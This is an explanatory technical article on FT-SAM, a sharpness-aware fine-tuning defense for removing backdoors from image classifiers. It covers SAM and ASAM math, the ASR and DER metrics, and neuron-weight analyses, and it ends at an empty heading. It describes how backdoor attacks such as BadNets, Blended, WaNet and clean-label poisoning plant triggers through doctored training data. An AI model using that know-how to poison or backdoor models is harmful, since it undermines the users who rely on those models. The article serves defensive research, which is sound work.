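# Sharpness-aware fine-tuning for removing backdoors from trained models

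## Background: backdoors, fine-tuning and flat minima

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model that makes it give an output an attacker chose in advance whenever the input carries a certain mark, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves normally. Purification means changing the trained model's weights to remove this rule while preserving normal accuracy. The simplest method is plain fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on a small set of clean examples, but it fails against many backdoors. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) proposed a variant called FT-SAM, which uses the same kind of clean data but looks for weights whose loss (the measure of error that training reduces) stays low when the weights change slightly.

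### The defender's position

Training a large network is expensive, so many users hand the job to a cloud provider or download a model that someone else has trained. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a dishonest supplier could hide a backdoor in such a model. Its street-sign classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carried a small sticker, called the trigger, yet lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary signs. A user who tests such a model on held-out images sees nothing wrong, because none of those images contains the trigger. The backdoor also survived when Gu and colleagues retrained a classifier of US signs to recognise Swedish ones, and the trigger still reduced accuracy by 25% on average.

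An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model that someone else trained. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, did this to existing models within minutes to hours, without the original training data. An attacker can also poison the training data without touching the model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added about 50 doctored images to a face-recognition training set of around 600,000, and the resulting model gave the attacker's label to over 90% of images containing the trigger.

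The defender has a few clean examples and the weights of a trained model of unknown origin. They cannot access the training set, and they do not know the trigger, the target class or whether the model has a backdoor. This setting is usual in the field. In *SoK*, a survey of 183 defenses, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 60% work after training, and they describe access to a clean holdout set as a standard assumption. This assumption is not trivial, since Zhu and colleagues draw their clean images from the same distribution as the model's training data.

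Most of the experiments use a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, that is 2,500 images. Other experiments use 10% or 1%, and 1% of CIFAR-10 is only 500 images. The other datasets are GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). The attacked models are two standard image classifiers, PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG19-BN.

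Clean examples provide little training signal for removing a backdoor. They contain no trigger, so the hidden rule causes no errors on them. A well-trained model also classifies most of them correctly already, so the gradients (the slopes that set the size of each training step) are small and the weights change little. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defenses, provides some evidence for this explanation. It compares two models with the same kind of backdoor but different poisoning rates, meaning the share of the training set that the attacker altered. The model with a 5% poisoning rate already scored 99% on the clean fine-tuning images. The model with a 10% rate scored 92%, and fine-tuning then changed its neuron activations far more and weakened the backdoor. Heavier poisoning can therefore leave a backdoor that is easier to remove, so a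 result for plain fine-tuning is hard to interpret without the poisoning rate.

### The attacks

Nine attacks recur in the experiments on FT-SAM. Among them, BadNets and Trojan use a fixed local pattern. For BadNets, the attacker pastes a small patch onto some training images and relabels them with a target class. In Zhu and colleagues' 2023 preprint, the patch for CIFAR-10 is a white 3×3-pixel square in the lower right corner. The all-to-one version (A2O) assigns every triggered image to one target class, while the all-to-all version (A2A) assigns triggered images from each class to the next class in the list. Liu and colleagues' Trojan attack uses a computed patch instead of an arbitrary one. The attacker picks a few internal neurons and adjusts the patch's pixels until those neurons respond strongly; in one illustration, the activation rises from 0.1 to 10. The attacker then retrains the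 later layers to link those neurons to the target class.

The Blended attack of Chen and colleagues spreads a faint trigger over the whole picture. Given an ordinary image x, a trigger image k and a blend ratio α, the poisoned picture is

α·k + (1 − α)·x

Zhu and colleagues use a Hello Kitty drawing with α = 0.1, so each pixel keeps 90% of its original value. Blended is an old attack, but it still worked against most of the defenses that Wu and colleagues tried.

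The low-frequency attack (LF) also uses a trigger that covers the whole image. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) showed in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* that common triggers introduce abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. A detector that used the image's frequency spectrum caught 98.5% of them on average. To avoid this weakness, Zeng and colleagues built a smooth trigger by passing each update of the pattern through a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail.

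In a sample-specific attack, the trigger differs from one image to the next. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a generator network to draw a new pattern for each image. They also trained the classifier to ignore patterns made for other images, and on CIFAR-10 it still correctly classified 88% of images with a mismatched trigger. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) introduced SSBA, in which an encoder network hides a message inside each image, a technique borrowed from steganography. *WaNet* (2021) warps each image slightly along a smooth field instead of adding a pattern, a distortion that people are bad at noticing. The pixel changes depend on the image, and Wu and colleagues class WaNet as sample-specific.

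All of these attacks rely on wrong labels, and anyone who inspects the data may notice a truck labeled "airplane". Clean-label attacks alter only images of the target class, so the labels stay correct. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that just stamping a trigger on such images does not work. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one class, because the model could classify the images by their content without relying on the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to classify before adding the trigger, either by making small pixel changes that raise the loss of a separate model or by using a generative network to shift them towards another class.

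This label-consistent attack is almost certainly what Zhu and colleagues call CLA, since they follow the default attack settings of BackdoorBench, which includes it. They cite an earlier poisoning paper for CLA, but the attack in that paper targets particular test images and, as Turner and colleagues note, its method does not carry over directly to backdoors. SIG, short for sinusoidal signal, also keeps its labels correct, but its faint pattern covers the whole image.

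The groups overlap, as the classification by Wu and colleagues makes clear:

| Attack | Group | Area of the trigger | Same trigger on every image? | Wrong labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed-pattern | Local | Yes | Yes |
| Trojan | Fixed-pattern | Local | Yes | Yes |
| Blended | Whole-image | Whole image | Yes | Yes |
| LF | Whole-image | Whole image | Yes | Yes |
| Input-aware | Sample-specific | Local | No | Yes |
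| SSBA | Sample-specific | Whole image | No | Yes |
| WaNet | Sample-specific | Whole image | No | Yes |
| SIG | Clean-label | Whole image | Yes | No |
| CLA | Clean-label | Local | Yes | No |

Zhu and colleagues set the poisoning rate to 10% in their main experiments. Each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 makes up a tenth of the data, so a clean-label attack at this rate alters every training image of the target class. The training set then contains no unaltered images of that class, which probably explains why the SIG and CLA models start at about 84.5% accuracy on ordinary images, while the others start between 91.8% and 94.0%. No class in GTSRB or Tiny ImageNet is large enough for a 10% rate, so the results on those datasets omit the two clean-label attacks.

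### Measuring a defense

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target. Turner and colleagues count only inputs from other classes:

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target | y ≠ target ]

Here f is the model, T adds the trigger, and y is the true class of x. Zhu and colleagues also exclude inputs whose true class is the target class. Without this exclusion, a perfect model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% on ten equally sized classes, because it would classify the target-class inputs correctly.

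A low ASR does not guarantee correct answers, since the model may assign a triggered stop sign to a class that is neither the correct one nor the attacker's target. Wu and colleagues separately measure robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies correctly. They found that defenses were worst at restoring the correct class on the datasets with the most classes.

A defense could also bring the ASR to zero by wrecking the model. Zhu and colleagues therefore introduced the defense effectiveness rating (DER), which combines both effects:

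DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in accuracy) + 1] / 2

On a CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor, FT-SAM cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.71% to 4.91%, a drop of 0.928. Clean accuracy fell from 93.44% to 92.44%, a drop of 0.010. The defense effectiveness rating (DER) is (0.928 − 0.010 + 1)/2 = 0.959, or 95.9%. A defense scores 50% if it has no effect or if it lowers clean accuracy by as many points as it lowers the ASR.

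The highest possible DER depends on how well the attack worked before the defense. The all-to-all BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 starts with an ASR of 74.42%, so even a perfect defense would score only 87.2%. DER also excludes gains in accuracy, such as the rise from 84.55% to 90.72% in the CLA model after FT-SAM. It works best for comparing defenses against the same backdoored model, alongside ASR and clean accuracy.

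### Sharp and flat minima

A network's loss surface is like a landscape in which each location is a setting of all the weights and the height is the loss at that setting. Training moves downhill towards a minimum, where no small step leads lower. The sharpness of a minimum is how fast the loss rises around it.

If a model has a single weight w and its loss near the minimum is ½·a·w², then a is the second derivative of the loss, or its curvature. If a = 1, moving the weight from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005. If a = 100, the same move raises it by 0.5. Both minima have a loss of zero, but the one with a = 100 is a hundred times as sharp.

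With many weights the curvature varies by direction. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss L. Near a minimum w, a small change ε in the weights gives

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ½·εᵀHε

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. A weight change of length ρ raises the loss most along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, λmax, where the increase is about ½ρ²·λmax. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. In a network with d weights, a random change of length ρ raises the loss by about ½ρ²·trace/d on average.

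λmax and the trace can rank the sharpness of minima differently. A valley with curvatures 100 and 1 is sharper than a round bowl with curvatures 60 and 60 when measured by λmax (100 versus 60), but less sharp when measured by trace (101 versus 120).

Researchers first sought flat minima to help models perform better on new data, not to remove backdoors. According to Zhu and colleagues, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave numerical support to the hypothesis that flat, wide minima generalize better. The intuition is that new data shift the loss landscape slightly, which hardly changes the loss at a flat minimum but can raise it substantially at a narrow one. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) later applied this idea to training by lowering the highest loss near the current weights.

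The link between flatness and generalization is disputed. One difficulty is that curvature depends partly on how a network divides scale among its weights, which doesn't affect its predictions. For example, suppose a model with two weights has output w₁·w₂·x and loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, so they generalize equally well. Yet λmax is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), and the trace equals λmax at both settings. A higher λmax in one network than in another may therefore reflect only a difference in how they divide scale among their weights.

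Even if flat minima generalize better, a model could in principle reach one and still keep its backdoor, because the defender can measure loss only on clean data. Zhu and colleagues chose SAM mainly because they had noticed that the neurons most involved in a backdoor tend to have large weights, which SAM perturbs more than small ones. Other researchers, however, have argued that backdoored models do sit in sharper minima. Two questions about FT-SAM are therefore whether it removes backdoors that plain fine-tuning leaves in place and, if so, whether flatness is the reason.

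## How sharpness-aware fine-tuning works

FT-SAM fine-tunes the suspect model on the defender's clean images using an existing method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM searches near the model's current weights for a point where the loss is high, and FT-SAM uses a form of SAM that lets large weights move further than small ones during this search.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low loss L(w). Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed looking for weights whose whole neighborhood has a low loss:

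min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

Here ε is a change to all the weights at once, and ‖ε‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The perturbation radius ρ limits that length. The inner maximum equals L(w) plus the largest rise in loss within the radius, and Foret and colleagues call this rise sharpness. Minimizing the maximum therefore penalizes both high loss and high sharpness.

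The sharpness-aware objective is justified by an upper bound on the loss on new data, which is the highest training loss at nearby weights plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. The bound applies to new data from the same distribution as the training data. A defender fine-tunes on clean images, so the bound gives no guarantee about images with a trigger.

Finding the exact inner maximum is impractical in a network with millions of weights, so SAM estimates it. Let g be the gradient of the loss at w. For a small ε,

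L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + gᵀε

The right-hand side is largest when ε points along g and uses the full radius, so SAM takes

ε = ρ·g/‖g‖

It then computes the gradient at the shifted weights w + ε and uses it to update the original weights:

w ← w − η·∇L(w + ε)

where η is the learning rate. The exact gradient of the inner maximum would contain a further term, because ε itself depends on w. That term requires second derivatives, and Foret and colleagues left it out to save computation.

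SAM's estimate can miss the direction in which the loss rises most. For example, in a valley with loss ½(100a² + b²), the curvature is 100 along a and 1 along b. At a = 0.001 and b = 1, the gradient is (0.1, 1), which points almost entirely along b, the flatter direction. With ρ = 0.1, SAM's step raises the loss by about 0.11, while a step of the same length along a would raise it by 0.51. A model trained with SAM may therefore still have sharp directions, and checking whether it has reached a flat minimum requires a separate measurement.

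### Letting large weights move further

SAM uses the same radius whatever the size of the weights, so its measure of sharpness can differ between models that make identical predictions. In the earlier two-weight model with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical predictions. But the highest loss within a radius of ρ = 0.1 is about 0.011 around (1, 1) and about 0.5 around (10, 0.1), where a change of 0.1 doubles the smaller weight.

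Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, removed this dependence by limiting proportional changes instead of absolute ones. Their constraint is

‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ, with T = diag(|w₁|, |w₂|, …, |w_d|)

The matrix T has the absolute values of the d weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each entry of T⁻¹ε is the change in a weight divided by that weight's size. If the two weights in the example change by proportions e₁ and e₂, their product becomes w₁w₂(1 + e₁)(1 + e₂). This product is the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the highest nearby loss is now about 0.011 at both.

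Kwon and colleagues found that this adaptive sharpness correlated more closely than ordinary sharpness with the generalization gap, the difference between training and test loss. Across models trained with different settings, the rank correlations were 0.64 and 0.17. Training with the adaptive objective also improved accuracy a little. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network reached 96.34% with ordinary training, 96.98% with SAM and 97.28% with the adaptive form, ASAM.

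Kwon and colleagues designed T to correct for scale. Zhu and colleagues adopted it in FT-SAM because it allows a larger perturbation to large weights, and they had observed large weights in backdoor-related neurons. This lets FT-SAM target the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

The observation concerns whole neurons, but T works on single weights, so a small weight in a neuron with a large norm can still be perturbed only slightly. Kwon and colleagues also tried a version that assigns every weight in a convolution filter the norm of the whole filter, which would fit the observation more closely. The two versions performed about equally well in their accuracy tests, and FT-SAM uses the weight-by-weight one.

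### Deriving the FT-SAM step

FT-SAM solves the problem

min over w of [ max over ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

where L is the average cross-entropy loss on the clean images. Cross-entropy is the standard loss for classifiers and is low when the model gives the correct class a high probability.

A change of variable turns the inner problem into the one that SAM already solves. Write u = T⁻¹ε for the vector of proportional changes. Then ε = Tu, and the constraint becomes ‖u‖ ≤ ρ. Expanding the loss to first order gives

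L(w + Tu) ≈ L(w) + gᵀTu = L(w) + (Tg)ᵀu

The last term is largest when u points along Tg and has length ρ:

u = ρ·Tg/‖Tg‖

Multiplying by T converts the proportional changes back into actual ones:

ε = ρ·T²g/‖Tg‖

For a single weight, the perturbation is εᵢ = ρ·wᵢ²·gᵢ/‖Tg‖. If two weights have equal gradients and one is four times as large as the other, its perturbation is sixteen times as large. A weight of zero gets no perturbation. Kwon and colleagues added a small constant to T for numerical stability, 0.01 in their image experiments, but the formula for FT-SAM has no such constant. Replacing T with the identity matrix gives ordinary SAM.

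### One batch, step by step

The algorithm of Zhu and colleagues repeats the following steps for each batch of clean images:

1. Compute the loss on the batch and its gradient g at the current weights w.
2. Build T from the absolute values of w and calculate ε.
3. Add ε to the weights and compute the gradient again on the same batch.
4. Return to w and subtract η times this second gradient.

The model never keeps the weights w + ε. They serve only as the place where the algorithm measures the slope.

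Each update needs two gradient computations in sequence, first at w to find ε and then at w + ε to update the weights. Plain fine-tuning needs only one per update. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), who developed a rival method, object that SAM affects both the running time of purification and clean accuracy.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights, 2 and 0.5, each with a gradient of 0.1, and ρ = 0.5. The gradient vector has length 0.141, so ordinary SAM moves each weight by 0.5 × 0.1/0.141 = 0.354.

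For the adaptive form, Tg is (0.2, 0.05), which has length 0.206, and T²g is (0.4, 0.025). The perturbations are 0.5 × 0.4/0.206 = 0.970 and 0.5 × 0.025/0.206 = 0.061. The large weight moves by 49% of its size and the small one by 12%.

The effect on the update depends on the curvature. To first order, the gradient at the shifted weights is g + Hε, where H is the Hessian. If H has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, each perturbation adds its own value to the gradient:

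| | Weight of 2 | Weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, ordinary SAM | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| Perturbation, adaptive form | 0.970 | 0.061 |
| Update gradient, plain fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Update gradient, ordinary SAM | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Update gradient, adaptive form | 1.07 | 0.16 |

With a learning rate of 0.01, plain fine-tuning lowers the large weight from 2 to 1.999. The adaptive form lowers it to 1.989, a change more than ten times as large.

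Dividing by ‖Tg‖ also means that the perturbations depend on the relative sizes of the gradients, not their overall scale. If both gradients were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the perturbations would stay at 0.970 and 0.061. The update gradient for the large weight would be 0.971, almost a thousand times its value in plain fine-tuning. This counters the problem of small gradients on clean images, but some of the extra movement may be noise, because the direction of tiny gradients depends heavily on which images happen to be in the batch.

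Zhu and colleagues checked the link between ρ and the gradient in real networks by varying ρ and averaging the gradient norm over the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer. In backdoored models, a larger ρ gave a larger average gradient norm across the attacks.

### Why the formula does not guarantee smaller weights

The stated aim of FT-SAM is to shrink the norms of backdoor-related neurons. The formula makes large weights change more, but whether they shrink or grow depends on the sign of the gradient. For example, if the gradient for the weight of 2 were −0.1, its perturbation would be −0.970 and its update gradient −1.07, so the weight would increase.

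The simple Hessian in the example also leaves out interactions between weights. Suppose each off-diagonal entry is −0.5. The large weight's perturbation then adds −0.5 × 0.970 = −0.485 to the small weight's update gradient, which falls from 0.16 to −0.32. Plain fine-tuning would lower the small weight slightly, while FT-SAM would raise it by about three times as much. FT-SAM can therefore make large changes to small weights too.

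One part of the objective does favor smaller weights, but the algorithm drops it. Putting the best ε back into the first-order expansion gives the quantity that FT-SAM approximately minimizes:

L(w) + ρ‖Tg‖

Since T contains the sizes of the weights, the derivative of ρ‖Tg‖ with respect to wᵢ includes the term ρ·wᵢ·gᵢ²/‖Tg‖. This term has the same sign as wᵢ, so subtracting it would pull the weight towards zero. The outer step omits exactly this term because it holds ε constant. In the worked example, the term would have added 0.049 to the large weight's update gradient and 0.012 to the small one's, so omitting it makes little difference there.

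A small experiment by Kwon and colleagues gives a further reason for caution. They trained two weights on a loss that is zero wherever w₁·w₂ = 0.04 and both weights are positive. Starting from (0.2, 0.05), ordinary SAM moved toward (0.2, 0.2), where the sharpness is lowest. ASAM went to a nearby point on the zero-loss curve and stayed there, because adaptive sharpness is the same all along the curve. Zhu and colleagues expected SAM with adaptive perturbations to reduce unusually large weight norms, but in this experiment only ordinary SAM evened out the weights.

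A deep network may behave differently from a model with two weights. Zhu and colleagues found that neuron norms fell after FT-SAM. Evidence that the norms shrink has to come from such measurements, because the formula doesn't determine whether they will.

### Published settings

Zhu and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 256 images, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0001. Momentum carries part of each update over into the next, and weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The radius and the number of epochs (passes through the clean set) depended on the dataset and the network:

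| Dataset | ρ, PreAct-ResNet18 | ρ, VGG19-BN | Epochs | Clean images (5%) | Updates, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 6 | 100 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 6 | 100 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| GTSRB | 8 | 6 | 50 | 1,960 | 400 |

At these settings, weight decay shrinks the weights by only about 1% over 1,000 updates. Each update removes a millionth of each weight (0.01 × 0.0001), and momentum multiplies the long-run effect by about ten. Plain fine-tuning used the same weight decay, so any larger fall in norms after FT-SAM must have another cause.

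Plain fine-tuning ran for the same number of epochs as FT-SAM, so FT-SAM had twice as many gradient computations. In their CIFAR experiments, Kwon and colleagues instead trained most models for 400 epochs with ordinary training and 200 with SAM or ASAM. A comparison at equal computation would give plain fine-tuning 200 epochs on CIFAR-10.

A radius of 2 limits the combined proportional change across all the weights. PreAct-ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so if they all changed by the same proportion, each would move by about 0.06%. The actual changes are uneven, and weights with a large product of size and gradient move by much more than 0.06%.

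Even so, these radii are larger than the usual ones for improving accuracy. Kwon and colleagues searched values up to 2 and settled on 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for ImageNet. The difference is similar for ordinary SAM, which has a default radius of 0.05. Zhu and colleagues used 0.5 when they tested their method without the adaptive matrix. They kept that value small to protect clean accuracy, because without the matrix ρ limits the absolute size of the change. The best radius for generalization may well be too small for removing a backdoor.

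### The BackdoorBench implementation

Zhu and colleagues released their code through BackdoorBench. Its documentation for *defense.ft_sam* describes the same loop as the published algorithm: draw a clean batch, change the weights within ρ to raise the loss, then take the outer step. A switch turns the adaptive form on or off.

The code also has options that go beyond the published algorithm. Label smoothing replaces fully certain training labels with slightly less certain ones. Two other options set a maximum and minimum for ρ, and a parameter, alpha, controls a step that splits the gradient into components. The two limits and alpha match GSAM, a variant of SAM that ties the radius ρ to the learning rate. GSAM reduces to ordinary SAM when alpha is zero and the two limits are equal.

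The BackdoorBench documentation gives no default values for these options, so anyone trying to reproduce the published results should set them explicitly and report them. The adaptive switch matters most, because ρ has a different meaning in each mode. Zhu and colleagues chose ρ = 0.5 for the non-adaptive mode, so a user who turned the switch off but kept ρ = 2 would move the weights four times as far as their setting does. If an outside evaluation reports only "ρ = 2", readers can't tell which method it tested.

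### Choosing the perturbation radius

Zhu and colleagues call ρ the most important setting in their method. They tested values from 1 to 8 on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, against the all-to-one BadNets, Blended, input-aware and low-frequency attacks. Small values did not always remove the backdoor completely, most clearly with Blended and the low-frequency attack. Larger values often removed it faster. Clean accuracy and attack success rate changed little over a wide range of ρ, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that the method is not very sensitive to it.

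They credit this stability to the adaptive matrix, which scales each perturbation to its weight. That explanation is plausible within one network, but the sweep covers only one dataset and architecture, and their own experiments used different radii. On PreAct-ResNet18, they used a radius ρ four times as large for Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB as for CIFAR-10. For models with poisoning rates of 5% and 1%, they adjusted ρ between 2 and 10, which they call a dynamic strategy, and found that this often worked better.

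The poisoning rate used in the sweep is uncertain. The conference paper reports 10%, but the preprint by Zhu and colleagues reports 5% for the same experiment. The rate can affect how hard a backdoor is to remove.

Zhu and colleagues note that when clean data are scarce, a smaller ρ protects accuracy but weakens the defense. When they kept ρ = 2 and reduced the clean set for the Blended model from 10% of the training data to 1%, clean accuracy after FT-SAM fell from 92.53% to 90.83%, but the ASR stayed below 5%.

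A real defender doesn't know the trigger, so unlike a researcher, they can't measure the attack success rate or tell from a sweep which radius is large enough. Choosing the radius that gives the best accuracy on held-out clean images, as Foret and colleagues did for SAM, would favor small radii, which are the most likely to leave a backdoor in place.

A more suitable rule is to raise ρ until clean accuracy falls by the most that the defender will accept. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues use a similar limit on lost accuracy to decide how much to prune in pruning defenses, which remove neurons instead of retraining them. Applied to FT-SAM, the rule would select the strongest purification within that limit, but it would not show whether the purification was strong enough to remove the backdoor.

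The starting accuracy can be a poor baseline for this rule. FT-SAM raised the CLA model's accuracy by about six points, so a defender who waits for accuracy to fall below its starting level could set ρ much too high. Comparing each result with a plainly fine-tuned copy of the model would avoid this, since plain fine-tuning raised accuracy almost as much.

The defender also needs to set aside some clean images to test accuracy, and small test sets give noisy estimates. At 92% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points with 500 images and 2.7 points with 100. Testing every version of the model on the same images makes the comparison less noisy. But a defender with only 500 clean images in total would still struggle to detect a drop of one point, and using some of them for testing would leave fewer for fine-tuning.

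The defender could also plant a known backdoor in a similar model, measure the ASR directly, and find the smallest ρ that removes the backdoor. That value would be a lower limit at best, because the unknown backdoor might be harder to remove than the planted one.

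## What changes inside the network: neuron weights and gradients

The FT-SAM formula makes large weights move further, but it does not determine whether they shrink. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu and colleagues therefore measured weights and gradients neuron by neuron. They concluded that backdoors rely on neurons with large weights, that plain fine-tuning barely changes those neurons, and that FT-SAM shrinks their weights. The measurements fit this explanation but do not establish that the shrinking removes the backdoor.

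### Why plain fine-tuning left the backdoor in place

Zhu and colleagues studied how plain fine-tuning fails on one model, a PreAct-ResNet18 with a Blended backdoor, trained on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. They fine-tuned it for 100 epochs on clean images equal to 5% of the training set. The attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%, and clean accuracy dropped from 93.44% to 92.48%.

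In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 neurons, plain fine-tuning changed most neurons' weight norms only slightly. A neuron here is one channel of the layer, a filter that the network applies at every position of the layer's input. Its weight norm is the square root of the sum of the filter's squared weights.

The gradients may explain this. At the start of fine-tuning, the gradient norms on a batch of 256 clean images were very small for all 512 neurons, and about the same for neurons that respond strongly to the trigger as for the others. Plain fine-tuning therefore made small changes and did not concentrate them on the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues had expected this because the model already fitted the clean images well.

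The FT-SAM paper also plots the features that enter the final classifier using t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional points in two dimensions that is designed to keep neighboring points together. The triggered images still formed their own cluster after plain fine-tuning, but they were scattered among the ordinary images after FT-SAM.

However, a backdoor can be removed without a large change in last-layer norms. Zhu and colleagues repeated the norm measurements for ten attacks at a 5% poisoning rate, and plain fine-tuning barely changed the norms in any of them. Yet at that rate it cut the ASR of all-to-one BadNets from 89.52% to 2.50%, and that of all-to-all BadNets from 65.85% to 0.93%. The filters may have changed direction while keeping their length, or the important changes may have occurred in other layers.

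### Trigger-activated change

To find the neurons involved in a backdoor, Zhu and colleagues used trigger-activated change (TAC), a measure that Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, had introduced. Let A_k(x) be the activations of neuron k on image x, one number for each position in the layer's output, and let x′ be the same image with the trigger. Over n images,

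TAC_k = (1/n) · Σ ‖A_k(xᵢ) − A_k(xᵢ′)‖

For example, if the trigger changes a neuron's activation on one image by 0.3 at one position and 0.4 at another, the distance for that image is 0.5. If the distance for a second image is 0.3, the neuron's TAC over the two images is their average, 0.4.

Computing TAC requires the trigger, which a real defender does not have. Zheng and colleagues proposed TAC for studying backdoors, not for removing them. FT-SAM instead uses weight size as a stand-in for TAC, so its rationale depends on how closely the two are related.

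### Norms and gradients after FT-SAM

Zhu and colleagues plotted weight norm against TAC for each of the ten attacks. They describe the two as highly correlated in every backdoored model, although they give no correlation coefficient. After FT-SAM, the norms were clearly lower overall and fell most in the neurons with the highest TAC.

Before purification, most norms in the layer lay between roughly 0.2 and 0.4. FT-SAM also reduced their variance to below that of both the backdoored model and the plainly fine-tuned one. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that the model relies more evenly on its neurons, so a few of them are less likely to dominate a decision.

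Because FT-SAM's perturbations scale with the square of the weight, a filter with a norm of 0.4 gets four times the perturbation of one with a norm of 0.2, if their gradients and patterns of weights are the same. The method therefore tends to perturb the large neurons in this layer more than the small ones, though it perturbs both.

FT-SAM's gradients were much larger than those of plain fine-tuning, and they rose with TAC. They are larger partly because FT-SAM computes them at a point where the loss is higher, so they would probably be larger in a clean model too. The rise with TAC is more informative because it means the largest updates go to the neurons that respond to the trigger.

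A further experiment tracked the gradients over the first few epochs. The model's starting ASR was 97.71%, the same as the Blended model's. The ASR fell to 28.26% after one epoch (about ten updates), 10.32% after three and 5.0% after seven. Most of the removal therefore happened in the first epoch of a 100-epoch run, before weight decay could have much effect. The gradients remained larger in high-TAC neurons until the backdoor was gone.

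Zhu and colleagues also found that ordinary SAM, without the adaptive matrix, perturbs neurons with large norms more than others. This seems to conflict with the claim that plain gradients are about equal across neurons. Ordinary SAM's perturbation is the plain gradient rescaled to length ρ, so a neuron with a larger perturbation must have a larger plain gradient. The most likely explanation is that plain gradients do differ between neurons, but too little to be noticeable next to the differences under FT-SAM. If so, plain fine-tuning does change large-norm neurons slightly more than others, and its main weakness is that its steps are small.

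### Whether large weights mark a backdoor

The correlation between norm and TAC follows partly from how a neuron computes its output. All the neurons in a convolutional layer receive the same input. If the trigger changes a patch of that input by Δ, the output of a neuron with weights w_k changes by w_k·Δ, which is at most ‖w_k‖·‖Δ‖ in magnitude. A neuron with larger weights therefore tends to respond more strongly to any change, whether a trigger or a shadow causes it. Some correlation between norm and TAC would probably appear in a clean model too. Zhu and colleagues did not plot a clean model, so their plots cannot show how much of the correlation is due to the backdoor.

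Zheng and colleagues had built a defense on this relationship. Their channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP) uses only the weights to compute an upper bound on how strongly each channel can respond to a change in the image, then deletes channels with unusually high bounds. If large weights reliably mark a backdoor, CLP should remove it. In Zheng and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, CLP cut the average ASR across seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81%.

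Other groups had less success with CLP. When Zhu and colleagues ran it on their CIFAR-10 models, the ASR fell to 2.09% for WaNet but stayed at 97.49% for Blended, 99.02% for the low-frequency attack (LF) and 99.99% for Trojan. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues tested it against six attacks in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), and it left an average ASR of 29% on CIFAR-10 and 52% on GTSRB. The choice of cutoff may explain some of these failures, since Zheng and colleagues found that the best cutoff varied between architectures. Even so, the results suggest that unusually large weights are an unreliable guide to which neurons to delete. FT-SAM may work better because it adjusts all the neurons and does not have to identify the right ones.

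Batch normalization also makes filter norms harder to interpret. It rescales each channel's output to a standard spread and then multiplies it by a separate learned factor. Doubling all the weights of a filter doubles its output, but the normalization that follows cancels the change. The filter's norm is therefore a poor measure of its influence on the prediction. Zheng and colleagues handled this by combining each convolution with its normalization into a single set of weights before comparing channels. Zhu and colleagues do not describe doing this for their norms.

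How much this matters depends on the layer. VGG19-BN normalizes the output of its convolutions. PreAct-ResNet18 normalizes before each convolution, and some versions have no normalization after the last one. In those versions, the weight norms in the last convolution directly affect the output, so the norm measurements may be more meaningful there than in other layers.

### Which neurons carry the backdoor

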